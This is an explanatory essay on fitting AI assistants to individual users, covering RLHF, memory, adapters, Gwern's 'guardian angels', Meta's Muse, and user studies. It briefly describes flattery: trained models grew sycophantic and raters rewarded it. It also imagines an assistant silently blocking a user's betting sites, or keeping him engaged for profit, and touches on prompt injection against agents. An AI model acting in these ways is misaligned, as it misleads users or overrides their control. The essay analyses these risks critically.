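# Aligning AI assistants to the values of individual users

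## What does it mean to align an AI assistant to one person?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Alignment is the work of steering such a program towards human goals, preferences or values. For most of the time these assistants have existed, the companies that build and host them did that work once for everybody. Personalised alignment is the proposal to do part of it again for each user, so that differences between people lead to differences in how their assistants behave.

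### One set of defaults for everybody

A developer starts with a model trained on a huge body of text. The model can continue almost any passage, but it has no consistent way of responding to a person's question. The developer therefore pays people to compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. The developer uses these ratings to train a second program, the reward model, to score answers, then adjusts the language model until its answers score well. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. The raters follow the developer's guidelines on what makes a good answer, so their ratings don't simply reflect their own taste.

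Usually fewer than 100 people do the rating for products that hundreds of millions use, according to Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*. Their earlier survey, *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), reports that five contractors supplied half the data behind one OpenAI system and that roughly 20 workers supplied 80 per cent of the data for an Anthropic one. Those were research datasets from the early 2020s, and commercial rater pools may be much larger now. It is hard to know because, as the survey notes, many developers say little about who their raters are.

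Pooling the ratings also loses minority preferences. Suppose 60 of 100 raters like short answers and 40 like long ones. The reward model will score short answers higher, and a language model trained hard on that score will write short answers nearly all the time, even for the 40 who prefer long ones. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a book-length study written largely at Google DeepMind, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) warn of this majority effect, and also that raters may shape how a model treats people quite unlike themselves. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) begins its case for user-specific models with the same problem, arguing that one reward signal cannot represent the preferences of a user who wants formal prose, another who wants casual prose and another who wants technical detail.

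Gabriel and colleagues also found that developers often did not disclose their guiding principles. OpenAI has published its own since 2024, partly because, according to its *Our approach to the Model Spec*, people need to understand how and why an AI system treats them as it does. Publication lets users read the defaults, but they all still get the same ones.

### The definition and the formula

Kirk and colleagues define personalised alignment as adapting a language model's output to an individual user, and they write the idea in the notation of language modelling. A model assigns a probability to a whole passage by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each one taken given the words before it:

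`p(w_1, ..., w_T) = p(w_1) × p(w_2 | w_1) × ... × p(w_T | w_1, ..., w_T-1)`

A typical factor in this product is `p(w_t | w_<t)`. Here `w_t` is the word at position t (strictly a token, which may be only a piece of a word), `w_<t` is all the text before that position, including the user's question, and the vertical bar means "given". Under personalised alignment each factor becomes

`p(w_t | w_<t, U_i)`

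where `U_i` stands for user number i. With the same preceding text, two users can now get two different probabilities for the next word.

Kirk and colleagues mention that WebGPT, an experimental OpenAI system, favoured Western and American reference points when asked what a wedding looks like. When a model with shared defaults completes the sentence "the bride usually wears", it gives "white" the same probability for every user. A personalised model can raise the probability of "red" for a user who has spent a month planning her own wedding in Jaipur with its help, and leave it unchanged for a user in Ohio.

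The notation puts no limit on what `U_i` contains or on what the adaptation is for, so a sales program that exploited a customer's loneliness to keep her talking would satisfy it. Kirk and colleagues list benefits, from saved time to a sense of ownership, but don't claim that the user would always endorse the result on reflection.

They exclude the practice of choosing among ready-made models. A person who browses a catalogue and picks the model closest to her community's outlook has selected a model, but the model hasn't adapted to her. They compare this to buying an off-the-shelf suit, which may fit well, particularly on someone of average build, but isn't cut to the wearer as a bespoke suit is. The 2023 paper similarly distinguishes personalisation from customisation, which it defines as adapting a model to a domain such as law or medicine. The boundary is less sharp in practice, since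 many risks and benefits are the same for a model that serves one person and a model that serves a small, like-minded group.

### Style, knowledge and values

*Personalisation within bounds* identifies three things a developer can fit to a person: style, knowledge and values. Style is the length, formality and technicality of answers. The paper calls fitting it "preference personalisation", which is easy to confuse with a wider sense of preference discussed below. Knowledge is what the assistant remembers about the user and uses later, such as a pupil's progress in algebra, a patient's medical history or the country whose law applies. Values are the user's ideology or ethical outlook. An assistant fitted to them changes its answers on contested matters, or its judgement of what needs saying at all, from one user to another.

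A mistake about style does little harm, and the user notices it at once. She can also correct errors of knowledge, since they concern facts. Values are harder, partly because a style preference or a fact about the user can reflect her values without stating them. OpenAI gives "I'm vegetarian" as an example of a detail for ChatGPT to remember. That records what the user eats, but not whether she avoids meat for her health, because she dislikes the taste, out of religious duty or out of concern for animals. These reasons can lead to different answers when she asks about leather shoes or a soup made with beef stock.

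### Instructions, preferences, interests and values

A further question is what an assistant should follow once it knows its user. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six candidates, which can be reduced to four without much loss: what a user says (instructions), what they would choose (preferences), what is good for them (interests), and what they think is right or important (values).

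A man might tell his assistant in March that he is giving up gambling and has promised his sister he will stop, then ask it one Saturday in May for betting tips on that evening's football.

The man plainly asks for tips and wants them, so a cleverer reading of his instruction does not help. His case differs from the usual worry about instructions, which is that they will be taken too literally, as when King Midas asked that everything he touched should turn to gold and got exactly that.

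His preferences look the same if the assistant infers them from his behaviour. He has asked about odds on eleven evenings since March, and an assistant built to satisfy that pattern would have the fixtures ready before he typed anything. Gabriel gives several reasons to distrust preferences inferred this way. People choose things that harm them out of ignorance or addiction, or because they care far more about tonight than next year, and people who have had little learn to want little. The assistant could instead try to work out what the man would choose if he were informed and thinking clearly, which might well be no tips at all. Gabriel points out that the assistant can't observe what he would choose under those conditions, and that a perfectly informed and clear-headed person can still have a harmful aim.

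The man's interests include his savings and his sleep, whatever he thinks of them on a Saturday night. An assistant that followed only his interests would refuse his request. If it were an agent, a system that can also act on his behalf, it might block the betting sites without asking him.

If he takes promises seriously and also hates being managed, the assistant that fits his values reminds him of what he told his sister and leaves the decision to him. That evening differs from the other three, and which one he gets depends on a design choice he probably never saw.

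In 2025, a CNET reporter asked ChatGPT and Gemini for betting advice, then asked a question that mentioned a gambling problem, then asked for betting advice again. According to Tulane University (2025), *CNET: I Asked AI Chatbots About Problem Gambling*, both gave him recommendations without acknowledging the question in between. Yumei He, a management scholar at Tulane, thought it likely that the systems had given more weight to the first request than to the mention of the problem. This was one journalist's trial on models that their developers have since replaced, so it is weak evidence of how often current assistants would do the same. It does show that having the relevant fact in the conversation is not enough unless the assistant also treats it as a reason against the request.

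*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences out of values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence of those deeper things but a poor target in itself. The man's eleven late-night questions about odds could point to money trouble or loneliness as easily as to a love of football. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), work on alignment rarely distinguishes explicitly between values and preferences, and the standard treatment of feedback treats a deep moral commitment and a superficial liking alike.

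Gabriel and colleagues tentatively propose that an assistant is aligned with a user when it benefits them, when they ask to be benefitted, in the way they expect. In the case of the Saturday request, this rules out the silent block, which he neither asked for nor expected. It seems to rule out the tips too, since they do him no good. Something like the reminder, or an open refusal, would still be acceptable. The definition is appealing because it protects users' control over their own lives, but its use of the word "benefits" reopens the dispute about preferences and interests.

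### How developers fit an assistant to a person

Four means are in use, and it helps to ask of each where `U_i` physically sits.

Users write custom instructions themselves. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes these instructions as direct guidance on what the assistant should know and how it should respond. ChatGPT passes this text to the model along with the user's messages.

Memory is the part of an assistant that stores facts and inferences about a user between conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's memory has changed since it launched in April 2024. At first, ChatGPT saved a note when a user gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember a trip to Singapore. These notes went out of date, and anything not saved was lost. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that builds a picture of the user from past chats without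 being asked. A stronger version began to reach paying American users in June 2026. It updates entries as time passes, for example by changing a planned July trip to Singapore to a past one.

OpenAI's own demonstration of ChatGPT's memory suggests how it can help a user. The user asks what to buy for automatic flash exposure with "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist, and the user has to work out which parts are compatible. With memory, it names the user's camera, housing and two makes of flash, recommends a specific trigger, and warns that probably no single trigger will work with both flashes. The example is an advertisement as well as evidence, but it shows that ChatGPT picks out stored details that seem relevant and uses them in its answer. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Google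 and Anthropic have also built lasting memory into Gemini and Claude.

Retrieval extends the same idea to documents. A search component looks through the user's files or mail for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input. ChatGPT can do this with uploaded files and, on some plans, with connected services such as Gmail. The answer can be no better than the search, a limit that *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) stresses.

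In all three cases `U_i` is ordinary text placed in front of the model, so it is technically part of `w_<t`. Fine-tuning instead changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. Retraining a whole model for each user would be far too expensive, so engineers commonly freeze the shared model and train a small add-on, called an adapter, on one person's data. If W is a table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters in the shared model, user i gets W + A_i B_i, where A_i is 4,096 by 8 and B_i is 8 by 4,096. The product is the same size as W, but the developer stores only 65,536 new numbers for that table instead of nearly 17 million.

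*YNTP-100* (2025), a benchmark drawn from 100 users, compares prompting and adapters with two other methods: training on pairs of answers, one personal and one generic, and using a separate module to rewrite a finished answer in the user's style.

Prompting a model with text about the user and training it on her preferences both have drawbacks. Text must fit into the space the model can read at once, so long histories need summarising and lose detail. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues that prompts steer surface behaviour far better than they reshape a model's reasoning, and predicts that a mixture will work best, with prompts for the immediate context and training for stable, long-term preferences. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, training needs more data than most individuals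 supply, may fit itself to accidents in that data, and costs more to run. The engineering papers give less space to legibility. A user can read and correct a sentence about herself, but she cannot make sense of 65,536 numbers. Even text may not show her everything, since OpenAI's help page says that the summary it shows may omit things and that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory made from it.

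### What users tell an assistant and what it infers

The user gives some of this information knowingly, by stating a preference, uploading a document or rating an answer. Kirk and colleagues call these explicit signals. The system infers implicit signals from the way someone phrases requests or from cues in conversation. In their account, explicit signals involve the user in a conscious, reflective process, while inference treats the user as a passive source of data. Kirk and colleagues expect inference to make profiling and invasions of privacy more likely, but they expect ratings to reinforce a user's existing selection of views more strongly.

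A large middle ground lies between the two. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once said that she likes Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. She made the remark knowingly, but not as guidance for lunch. ChatGPT's memory has shifted towards this middle ground with the move from saved notes to dreaming, since the system now gathers what comes up in passing as well as what the user asks it to keep.

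A deeper difficulty with inferring goals from behaviour, which Gabriel takes from early work on reverse-engineering goals, is that any observed behaviour would be the best choice under many different goals. A man who enjoys betting, one chasing his losses and a journalist testing a chatbot could all type the same requests as the CNET reporter.

### Four parties

The formula has a symbol only for the user. But the developer builds the model and decides what goes into `U_i`, and what the assistant helps its user do affects other people. Gabriel and colleagues therefore treat alignment as a relation among the AI system, the user, the developer and society. They call an assistant misaligned when it disproportionately favours one of these at another's expense, and they list six such cases.

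The gambler's assistant can illustrate most of these forms of misalignment. If it keeps him talking about odds because time in the app earns the developer money, it favours the developer over the user. If it helps him write a false hardship letter to raise a stake, it favours the user over society. A rule so strict that it stops a statistics teacher from discussing betting odds favours society over the user. An assistant might also favour the AI system over the user by nudging him towards wants that are easier for it to satisfy. The remaining two forms favour the AI system or the developer over society, for instance when manipulated users spread falsehoods or when a company saves money by leaving others exposed to a risk. Gabriel and colleagues add failures that help nobody, such as a breakdown that loses a user's records.

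They deliberately leave one imbalance off the list. Strong privacy protection may favour the user over the developer by denying the company valuable data. They still consider such an assistant properly aligned, though it may not make a viable business.

For Gabriel and colleagues, then, a good fit between assistant and user is only part of alignment; assistants should be "loyal but not too loyal". Kirk and colleagues similarly propose three tiers of limits, set by law, the developer and the user. Much depends on the word "disproportionately", but neither group has a measure for it. Gabriel and colleagues would leave it to principles that come out of fair public deliberation, and they acknowledge that the developer's early design choices have considerable influence in the meantime.

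## What kinds of personal assistant have been proposed?

Between December 2025 and October 2026, an essayist, the head of Meta and a technology writer each described an AI that would serve one person, and two companies released agents meant to do so. None of them waited for the public deliberation that Gabriel and colleagues recommend. They also don't all mean the same thing by "serve". An assistant can do what a person asks, what she would have done herself, or what is good for her, and the case of the gambler who wanted Saturday's odds shows how much these can differ.

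### Doing what the user asks

Most plans for a digital assistant start from the idea of a servant who runs errands. Apple had something similar in mind when it bought the voice assistant Siri in 2010, and in October 2026 the Hindustan Times called the result "disappointingly moronic". The writer Doc Searls had a bolder idea in his *Wall Street Journal* essay "The Customer as a God", which predicted an economy where customers would hold the power that sellers now have. In Imagining the Digital Future's *AI is the world's largest magic 8 ball* (2026), he admits that this economy hasn't arrived. He still thinks personal AI is worth working towards, though he doesn't expect to live to see it.

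Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, expects such an assistant within a few years. His letter *Personal Superintelligence* (2025) contrasted AI that empowers individuals with AI that replaces large parts of society. His later *The Future is for Everyone*, which ThePrint dates to 10 August 2026, argues that wide access to superintelligence, AI beyond human ability, keeps power in balance. In it he promises everyone an agent that understands them, their goals and everything they care about, and that works around the clock on their health, career, finances and hobbies. His own agent watches him train and gives him feedback, plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter at weekends, and orders the ingredients.

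Zuckerberg argues that each person should decide what matters, because history shows that "there is no single objective answer to how people define the best life". His agent would therefore follow the goals that users state. He also promises that it will improve people's health and finances, but an agent that gave a gambler the odds he asked for would improve neither.

Zuckerberg promises free versions for billions of people. Those who want more computing power will pay for it through an auction, which he says will direct capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable. Bids depend on what people can afford as well as what they value, so two users with the same goal could get very different amounts of work from the same agent.

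### Doing what the user would do

Gwern Branwen's essay *Guardian Angels* (2025, revised June 2026) proposes training a language model on one person's emails, notes and chats until it emulates her personality, preferences and values, then letting it direct other agents for her. The aim is to reduce what economists call the principal-agent problem by making the agent as similar as possible to the person it acts for, the principal. The problem is that agents have interests of their own. For example, an estate agent on a small commission would rather sell your house this week than wait two months for a better price.

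A phone call to his great-aunt partly prompted Gwern's thinking. Her voicemail was always full because she no longer trusted herself to recognise scams and had her daughter screen every call. Gwern expects that he too will soon face more AI-written deception than he can detect, and he wants a screener that knows him as well as a daughter would.

Gwern thinks that giving an ordinary assistant a description of its user, the obvious way to personalize it, fails for reasons that a better description wouldn't fix. Training on pooled ratings, he argues, gives a model a bland personality that persists despite the description. A lifetime of letters and books also won't fit into even the largest context window, the amount of text a model can read at once. More fundamentally, he believes that a frozen model, one whose parameters no longer change, mostly uses the text in its window as a clue to which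 of its existing patterns applies. If its training contained nothing like this user, it has no pattern that fits her. Her corrections don't change the model either, so she may have to repeat them in the next session.

Gwern's evidence is largely his own judgement of how well models understand him. He has published millions of words, and he thinks GPT-3 understood him better in 2020 than GPT-5.5 Pro did in 2026, although GPT-5.5 Pro is far larger and had access to far more of his writing. He also says that OpenAI blocks requests to copy a particular author's style, so some of the decline may come from company policy rather than the limits of prompting.

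Gwern would instead let the model go on learning while it is in use. The technique, dynamic evaluation, was standard for the language models of the 2010s. After each new piece of the user's text, the system adjusts the model's parameters to make that text less surprising:

`θ_(t+1) = θ_t − η × ∇L(x_t; θ_t)`

Here `θ_t` is all the parameters at step t, `x_t` is the next piece of text, and `L` is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that text. `∇L` points in the direction that would increase the loss fastest, so the minus sign moves the parameters the other way, and `η` is a small number that sets the size of the step. Suppose a woman signs her letters "Yours in haste", and the model gives "haste" a probability of 0.05 after "Yours in". Its loss on that word is about 3.0. If a few more letters raise the probability to 0.2, the loss falls to about 1.6. As with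 an adapter, `U_i` is stored in the parameters, but now it changes whenever she writes something.

A model that trains only on one person's letters can lose its other skills. Gwern would prevent this by mixing in some general text, which would add perhaps 5 per cent to the computation. A harder problem is that models tend to memorise a new fact in its original wording and then fail to recall it when a question is worded differently. He would have the model paraphrase the user's material, write questions and answers about it, and train on the results. By his rule of thumb, adjusting the parameters takes about twice as much computation as reading the text, so the model would need at least three times as much as a frozen one of the same size. He hopes to offset some of that by using a smaller model with a shorter context window.

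A model trained on a person's old letters learns only from the situations they cover, and most of those are similar. Gwern therefore wants the model to ask its principal well-chosen questions, a method called active learning. One way to choose them is to train several slightly different copies of the model on the same person and look for cases where their predictions differ. If three copies put the chance that she would accept an invitation to speak in Leeds at 0.93, 0.95 and 0.96, asking her would waste her time. If they put her chance of accepting one from a tobacco company at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the assistant asks her and trains on her answer. Gwern expects the assistant to ask many questions at first and later only a few hard ones a day.

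He draws confidence from mathematical results on imitation, such as those for an algorithm called DAgger. These results set a limit on how much a learner can lose through its mistakes if it can keep consulting the person it imitates. But they compare the learner with the best imitation that its type of model can produce, and don't show that this imitation would be good.

Gwern calls such a twin trustworthy because it shares its principal's values by definition. In a discussion of *Guardian Angels* on the forum LessWrong, one reader replied that a twin with a person's values need not be her ally. If a novelist wants above all to win the Booker Prize herself, a perfect copy of her would want to win it too and would be her rival. The same reader objected that Gwern wants the twin to produce what its principal would have produced "but with higher quality". In the reader's view, making an imitation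 of a person smarter without introducing any new flaw is nearly the whole alignment problem.

Another reader asked whether the twin of a woman addicted to online sports betting should find her better odds or help her stop. Gwern says that a guardian angel should help the person it serves develop her ideals, which suggests helping her stop if that is her ideal. But the training he describes rewards a model for predicting what she writes, so if she keeps asking about odds, an accurate twin will learn to seek them. The twin's questions to her could correct this if they cover the betting and she answers when she wants to stop.

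Gwern also expects a twin to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. An ordinary assistant will act for anybody, so it may treat the attacker's text as an order. A model trained to act as one particular woman has no reason to send her passwords to a stranger. A sceptic on LessWrong replied that attackers would instead pass off their text as new information about her personality. There is little evidence yet for either claim. In summer 2026 Gwern was exploring a prototype, a model of under 100 billion parameters that would be trained on about a gigabyte of his own messages and essays. He would count it a success if he could type one sentence and get back an essay fit to publish under his name. He imagines a finished service costing more than $1,000 a month, with chief executives and researchers as its first customers.

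### Doing what is good for the user

Neither Gwern nor Zuckerberg would let an assistant overrule its user for her own good. Gwern forbids a guardian angel to guide its user in any way that doesn't derive from her. The LessWrong reader who raised the betting case considered an assistant that acted as a life coach and helped people overcome their compulsions, but saw a problem with it. A woman who is losing her faith may want help keeping it one year and help leaving it the next. An always-present coach with more influence than any friend could make that decision for her while appearing only to help.

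*Most Improbable Agent of You* (October 2026), by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, describes an assistant with a more definite aim, which is to help its user become unique. Kelly hopes that all people will become the most improbable version of themselves, doing work that only they can do, and he argues that an assistant shared by eight billion people can't help any of them to be unique. So he wants an AI that he has trained himself, on his experiences and influences and on the people he most admires, perhaps on the classics instead of everything. Teacher AIs would help to educate it, and people would have opinions about which teachers were best.

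This is as much an account of what is good for people as a design for software, and many people would not recognise themselves in it. A widower who wants help with his bills and someone to talk football with may not want to become improbable. In the later *New Units of Knowledge* (November 2026), Kelly concedes that eight billion slightly different AIs would mostly add trivial variety, and that only some differences deserve attention.

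Kelly's AI would also belong to its user and run on her own device. He estimates that the cost of a given level of AI ability halves every six or seven months, so a model as good as today's best could run on a personal device within a few years, and an individual could afford to train one from scratch within about a decade. Ten years at that rate is about 18 halvings, which would cut the cost of a billion-dollar training run to roughly $4,000. The training forecast needs the trend to hold for an unusually long time, but running a model at home, or adjusting a copy of one, needs far fewer halvings.

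She would then own an AI that was ten years out of date. Kelly thinks it would be good enough for 99 per cent of what most people need, much as a gigabit connection is. That is plausible for recipes and calendars, but less so for catching scams, since the scammers will have newer models. Gwern, who cares most about security, advises against running the assistant at home, because houses have power cuts and burglaries and people do not want to maintain servers. He would put each guardian angel on a tamper-proof machine in a data centre, which its principal could verify over an encrypted connection.

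### Muse and Instinct

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026 (*Introducing Muse*, 2026) and brought it to the UK in late November. According to *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026), each user's Muse has its own virtual computer in the cloud, where it can open a browser, fill in forms, book travel, chase a refund or negotiate a bill. It keeps working after the user closes the app and gets back to them when something changes. It remembers details the user mentioned once, such as a dinner party, and offers suggestions without being asked. Users can give it a name, a personality and one of hundreds of voices. Muse must get the user's approval before it sends an email or buys anything, and it can pay with a digital card number made for agents, so that it never handles the user's own.

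Instinct, a one-year-old startup that has raised $1.4 billion, works through text messages on iMessage or WhatsApp. The Hindustan Times reports that its agents check people in for flights, track down sold-out concert tickets and arrange dinners with friends. Users need an invitation from a friend or a place on the company's waiting list. Instinct told the paper that about half of those who sign up still use it weekly after the first month. The number of users was growing by about 10 per cent a day, which would double it roughly every week. An invitation-only service attracts keen users and starts from a small base, so neither figure is much of a guide to how the general public would take to it.

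There is far more independent evidence that people use Muse. Sensor Tower, a data company, counted over 10 million downloads in a little over a month, against 3.7 million for ChatGPT's mobile app over the same span after its release. The comparison overstates Muse's advantage, because ChatGPT had already been on the web for months when its app came out. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported internal data showing that, a few weeks after the launch, more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week and more than 4 million used it in some way. According to *Chart of the Week*, from the investors' newsletter Banyan Hill, Zuckerberg said on 21 October that about a quarter of Muse's 10 million users used it on a typical day. He said the cost of computing was one reason Meta had not launched it worldwide, and that he hoped to make it more than ten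 times as efficient within a year.

Both products need access to things like a user's calendar or credit card. The Hindustan Times describes a personal agent without them as little more than a chatbot. The website Observer describes the change as a move from trusting an AI's answers to trusting it to act. Instinct says that about 40 per cent of its users connect a credit card within three weeks. These users risk errors as well as loss of privacy. The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Muse sent one person a message containing random bank balances, and that Meta's own staff had complained about its performance. Most of the faults apparently came from a bug that Meta has since fixed. The agents also depend on other companies' consent. Amazon has blocked both, while Shopify and several airlines and shops have agreed to let in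 one or both.

Muse is closer to Zuckerberg's vision than to the other two. It runs errands around the clock, and in the UK it is free for most everyday tasks, with subscriptions for people who want more, according to RTTNews' *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent Muse In UK* (2026). It is still well short of an agent for everyone that understands everything its user cares about. In his essay, Zuckerberg also promises privacy like that of WhatsApp's encryption, which prevents anyone else from accessing a user's information, but Muse users have to opt out to keep Meta from training its AI on their conversations.

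Gwern would probably class Muse among the chatbots he complains about, because Meta describes a shared model, Muse Spark, with a memory and a personality that the user picks, and doesn't claim to retrain the model for each person. Muse and Gwern's guardian angel also differ in when they consult the user. Muse asks based on the kind of action, so it requires approval for a purchase even from a user who has bought the same cat food every month for six years. A guardian angel would ask when it was unsure of her wishes, so it would reorder the cat food and check with her about the choice of hotel. Gwern's rule would spare her many pointless approvals, but it relies on the model recognizing when it is unsure, while Muse's rule protects her even when the model is confidently wrong.

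Instinct has published less about how it works. Its founder, Noah Shinn, says that users "should always be in control of their data", but Instinct, like Muse, is a company's service, and neither gives users what Kelly has in mind. Meta likens Muse's virtual computer to "a laptop that's just for you", but the computer is in a data centre and Meta supplies the model that runs on it.

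## Why might a person be better off with an assistant fitted to them?

Gwern, Zuckerberg and Kelly all assume that people benefit from an assistant fitted to them. Kirk and colleagues list the possible benefits in their 2024 paper. For the individual, these are efficiency (fewer messages to get a result), usefulness (a better result), respect for the user's values, autonomy, and empathy or companionship. For society, they are the inclusion of people whom current models serve badly (such as speakers of dialects), better representation of different outlooks, wider participation in shaping AI, and more productive work. They also list risks, since users may become dependent on a very useful assistant.

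There are two arguments for fitting an assistant to its user. One is that a fitted assistant gives better answers and saves effort, which experiments can test. The other is that people are entitled to decide how a tool that advises them behaves, which could be true even if the answers were no better. Similarly, a woman who paints her kitchen a colour that all her friends dislike still gains something by choosing it herself.

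### What tailoring can add

Suppose n users rate several possible responses to the same question, and write `u_i(r)` for user i's rating of response r. A developer with a single default can do no better than choose the response with the highest average rating. A developer who could tailor perfectly would give each user her own favourite. The gain from tailoring is the difference between the two averages:

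`G = (1/n) Σ_i max_r u_i(r) − max_r (1/n) Σ_i u_i(r)`

Here `Σ_i` sums over the users, and `max_r` takes the highest value among the responses. Suppose A likes long answers, B likes short ones and C likes something in between. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) includes an experiment with these three types of user.

| User | Long answer | Medium answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
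| A | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Average | 5.33 | 6.33 | 5.00 |

The best shared response is the medium one, with an average of 6.33. If each user gets her favourite, the average is (9 + 9 + 7) / 3 = 8.33, so G is 2.0. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues that pooled training satisfies every user only partly. That is true of A and B, but C gains nothing because the medium response is already her favourite.

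G can't be negative, because nobody rates the shared response above her own favourite. But a real assistant has to guess which user it is serving. If it mistakes B for A and sends B the long answer, that one mistake lowers the average to (9 + 2 + 7) / 3 = 6.0, which is below the shared default.

An assistant that can't tell A from B should therefore often give the medium answer. If p is the probability that the user is B, the short answer scores 9p + 2(1 − p) on average, while the medium answer scores 6 for either user. The short answer has the higher average only when p is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent.

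A developer can also tailor to groups. Giving A and C one answer and B another raises the average to 7.67, two-thirds of the way to perfect tailoring. Grouping A with B leaves it at 6.33. The benefit therefore depends on whether the people in a group want the same thing, and language seems to be a good guide to that. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) finds that voters on Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers, agree far more within a language than overall. Grok-4, one of the top five models overall, came 52nd among voters using Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew.

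### How much people differ

The same question arose for search engines long before it did for chatbots. In *Characterizing the Value of Personalizing Search* (2007), Teevan, Dumais and Horvitz asked 15 people to rate how relevant search results were to them personally. Three of them described almost the same aim for the query "Microsoft", which was to find information about the company. Of the 31 results that at least one of them found relevant, all three gave the same rating only to the company's home page.

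Compared with the search engine's own ranking, the best possible shared ranking scored 23 per cent higher and the best ranking for each individual scored 38 per cent higher. A better shared ranking could therefore achieve about three-fifths of the possible improvement without personalisation. The figures come from five queries, and the gap between shared and individual rankings grew as the researchers added people.

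Perfect individual rankings are also hard to produce. Teevan, Dumais and Horvitz (2010), in *Potential for Personalization*, built a system that ranked search results by their similarity to documents on the user's computer or by the websites she had visited. Ranking by documents scored 0.47 out of 1 and ranking by website history scored 0.53, while the engine's ordinary ranking, which drew on data from the whole web, scored 0.57. They concluded that personal signals should be combined with the shared ranking, and reported that personalised search then got more clicks.

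*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) compared the overall Arena ranking of 20 chatbots with separate rankings for 115 active users. The average correlation was 0.43 by one standard method and 0.04 by another, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The paper concludes that overall rankings fail most individuals. But some of these users had cast only 25 votes, far fewer than the 190 possible pairs of models. Thin data is a likely reason the two methods gave such different results from the same votes.

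This kind of noise also makes G look bigger than it is. Chance has often raised a user's highest rating, whereas averaging over many users cancels most of the noise in the shared term.

Users' complaints also suggest that there is a lot of room for tailoring. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 cases selected from conversations that users of a large Chinese assistant had marked as unsatisfactory. Wordiness, misread intentions and unfinished tasks accounted for 63.8 per cent of the cases, and factual errors for only 6.8 per cent. Errors are probably more common than that, because users notice when an answer is too long more easily than when it is wrong. Some of the wordy answers would also have been too long for anybody.

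### Do people prefer tailored answers?

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PRISM-X* with the people for whom they had tailored the models. In 2023, 1,500 people had rated answers from 21 language models and written a few sentences on how they wanted AI to behave. Two years later, 530 of them came back and talked to four versions of Llama, Meta's open model, without knowing which was which. One was the ordinary model, and another had a description of the participant in its prompt. The researchers trained a third on everyone's pooled ratings. They trained the fourth on the same ratings but also learned ten vectors for each user, its `U_i`, which the system placed in front of whatever the user typed.

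| Version of the model | Chosen as best first answer | Rating out of 100, compared with ordinary model | Hypothetical weekly price, compared with ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.0% | – | – |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Trained for the individual | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |

Three-quarters of the improvement in ratings came from training on a varied group of people, and individual tailoring added only about 1.5 points out of 100. One reason may be that people who ask about different things tend to want different kinds of answer, so a model trained on the whole group can adapt to the question without knowing the user.

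Putting the description in the prompt made participants less likely to choose the model's answers, mostly because it led the model to write shorter ones. Every extra 100 characters in a first answer multiplied the odds of participants choosing it by 1.57. Adjusting for length removed most of the negative effect of prompting, while the individually trained model kept some of its lead. The trained models had only 8 billion parameters, and current commercial assistants may make much better use of a description.

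The experiment also casts doubt on ratings as a measure of benefit. Training made the models more sycophantic (readier to flatter and agree), and participants rated the more sycophantic answers higher. A model that learns one person's ratings therefore also learns that person's weaknesses as a rater. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reviews other studies in which raters favoured long, assertive or agreeable answers regardless of which quality they were asked to judge.

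Zhu, Yang and Zhang (2024) were more confident in an earlier paper, *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models*, where they asked whether an assistant aligned with its user's values is a good assistant and answered "Certainly." Each evaluator took a 120-question personality test, and the researchers shifted the internal activity of a Llama model towards that person's answers. On 300 general prompts, evaluators preferred the matched assistant 38 per cent of the time and declared a tie 31 per cent.

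That count apparently compared the fitted assistant with the unmodified model, which would have won the other 31 per cent, so the lead was small. The paper's claim of success rests on a comparison with a deliberately mismatched assistant, made by inverting the evaluator's test answers. This comparison shows that a bad fit hurts, as it did when B got A's answer, but not how much a good fit helps. A personality test also measures how people tend to behave, which is not the same as what they think is right.

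Even over several sessions, people may not find a personalised assistant more useful. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind trial by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot remembered earlier sessions for one group, had a summary of a long questionnaire about their lives for another, and had no information about the control group. Participants clearly noticed the personalisation but did not rate the personalised chatbots as more useful, competent or appropriate. Ratings of usefulness and competence rose over the week at much the same rate in all three groups.

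On the first day, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice. The researchers suggest that people may find it presumptuous for a stranger to know so much about them. But the chatbot with memory had nothing to remember that day, only instructions to personalise, and the researchers acknowledge that these may explain the difference. A person who spends fifteen minutes describing a quarrel with her brother also gives even the control chatbot most of the information it needs.

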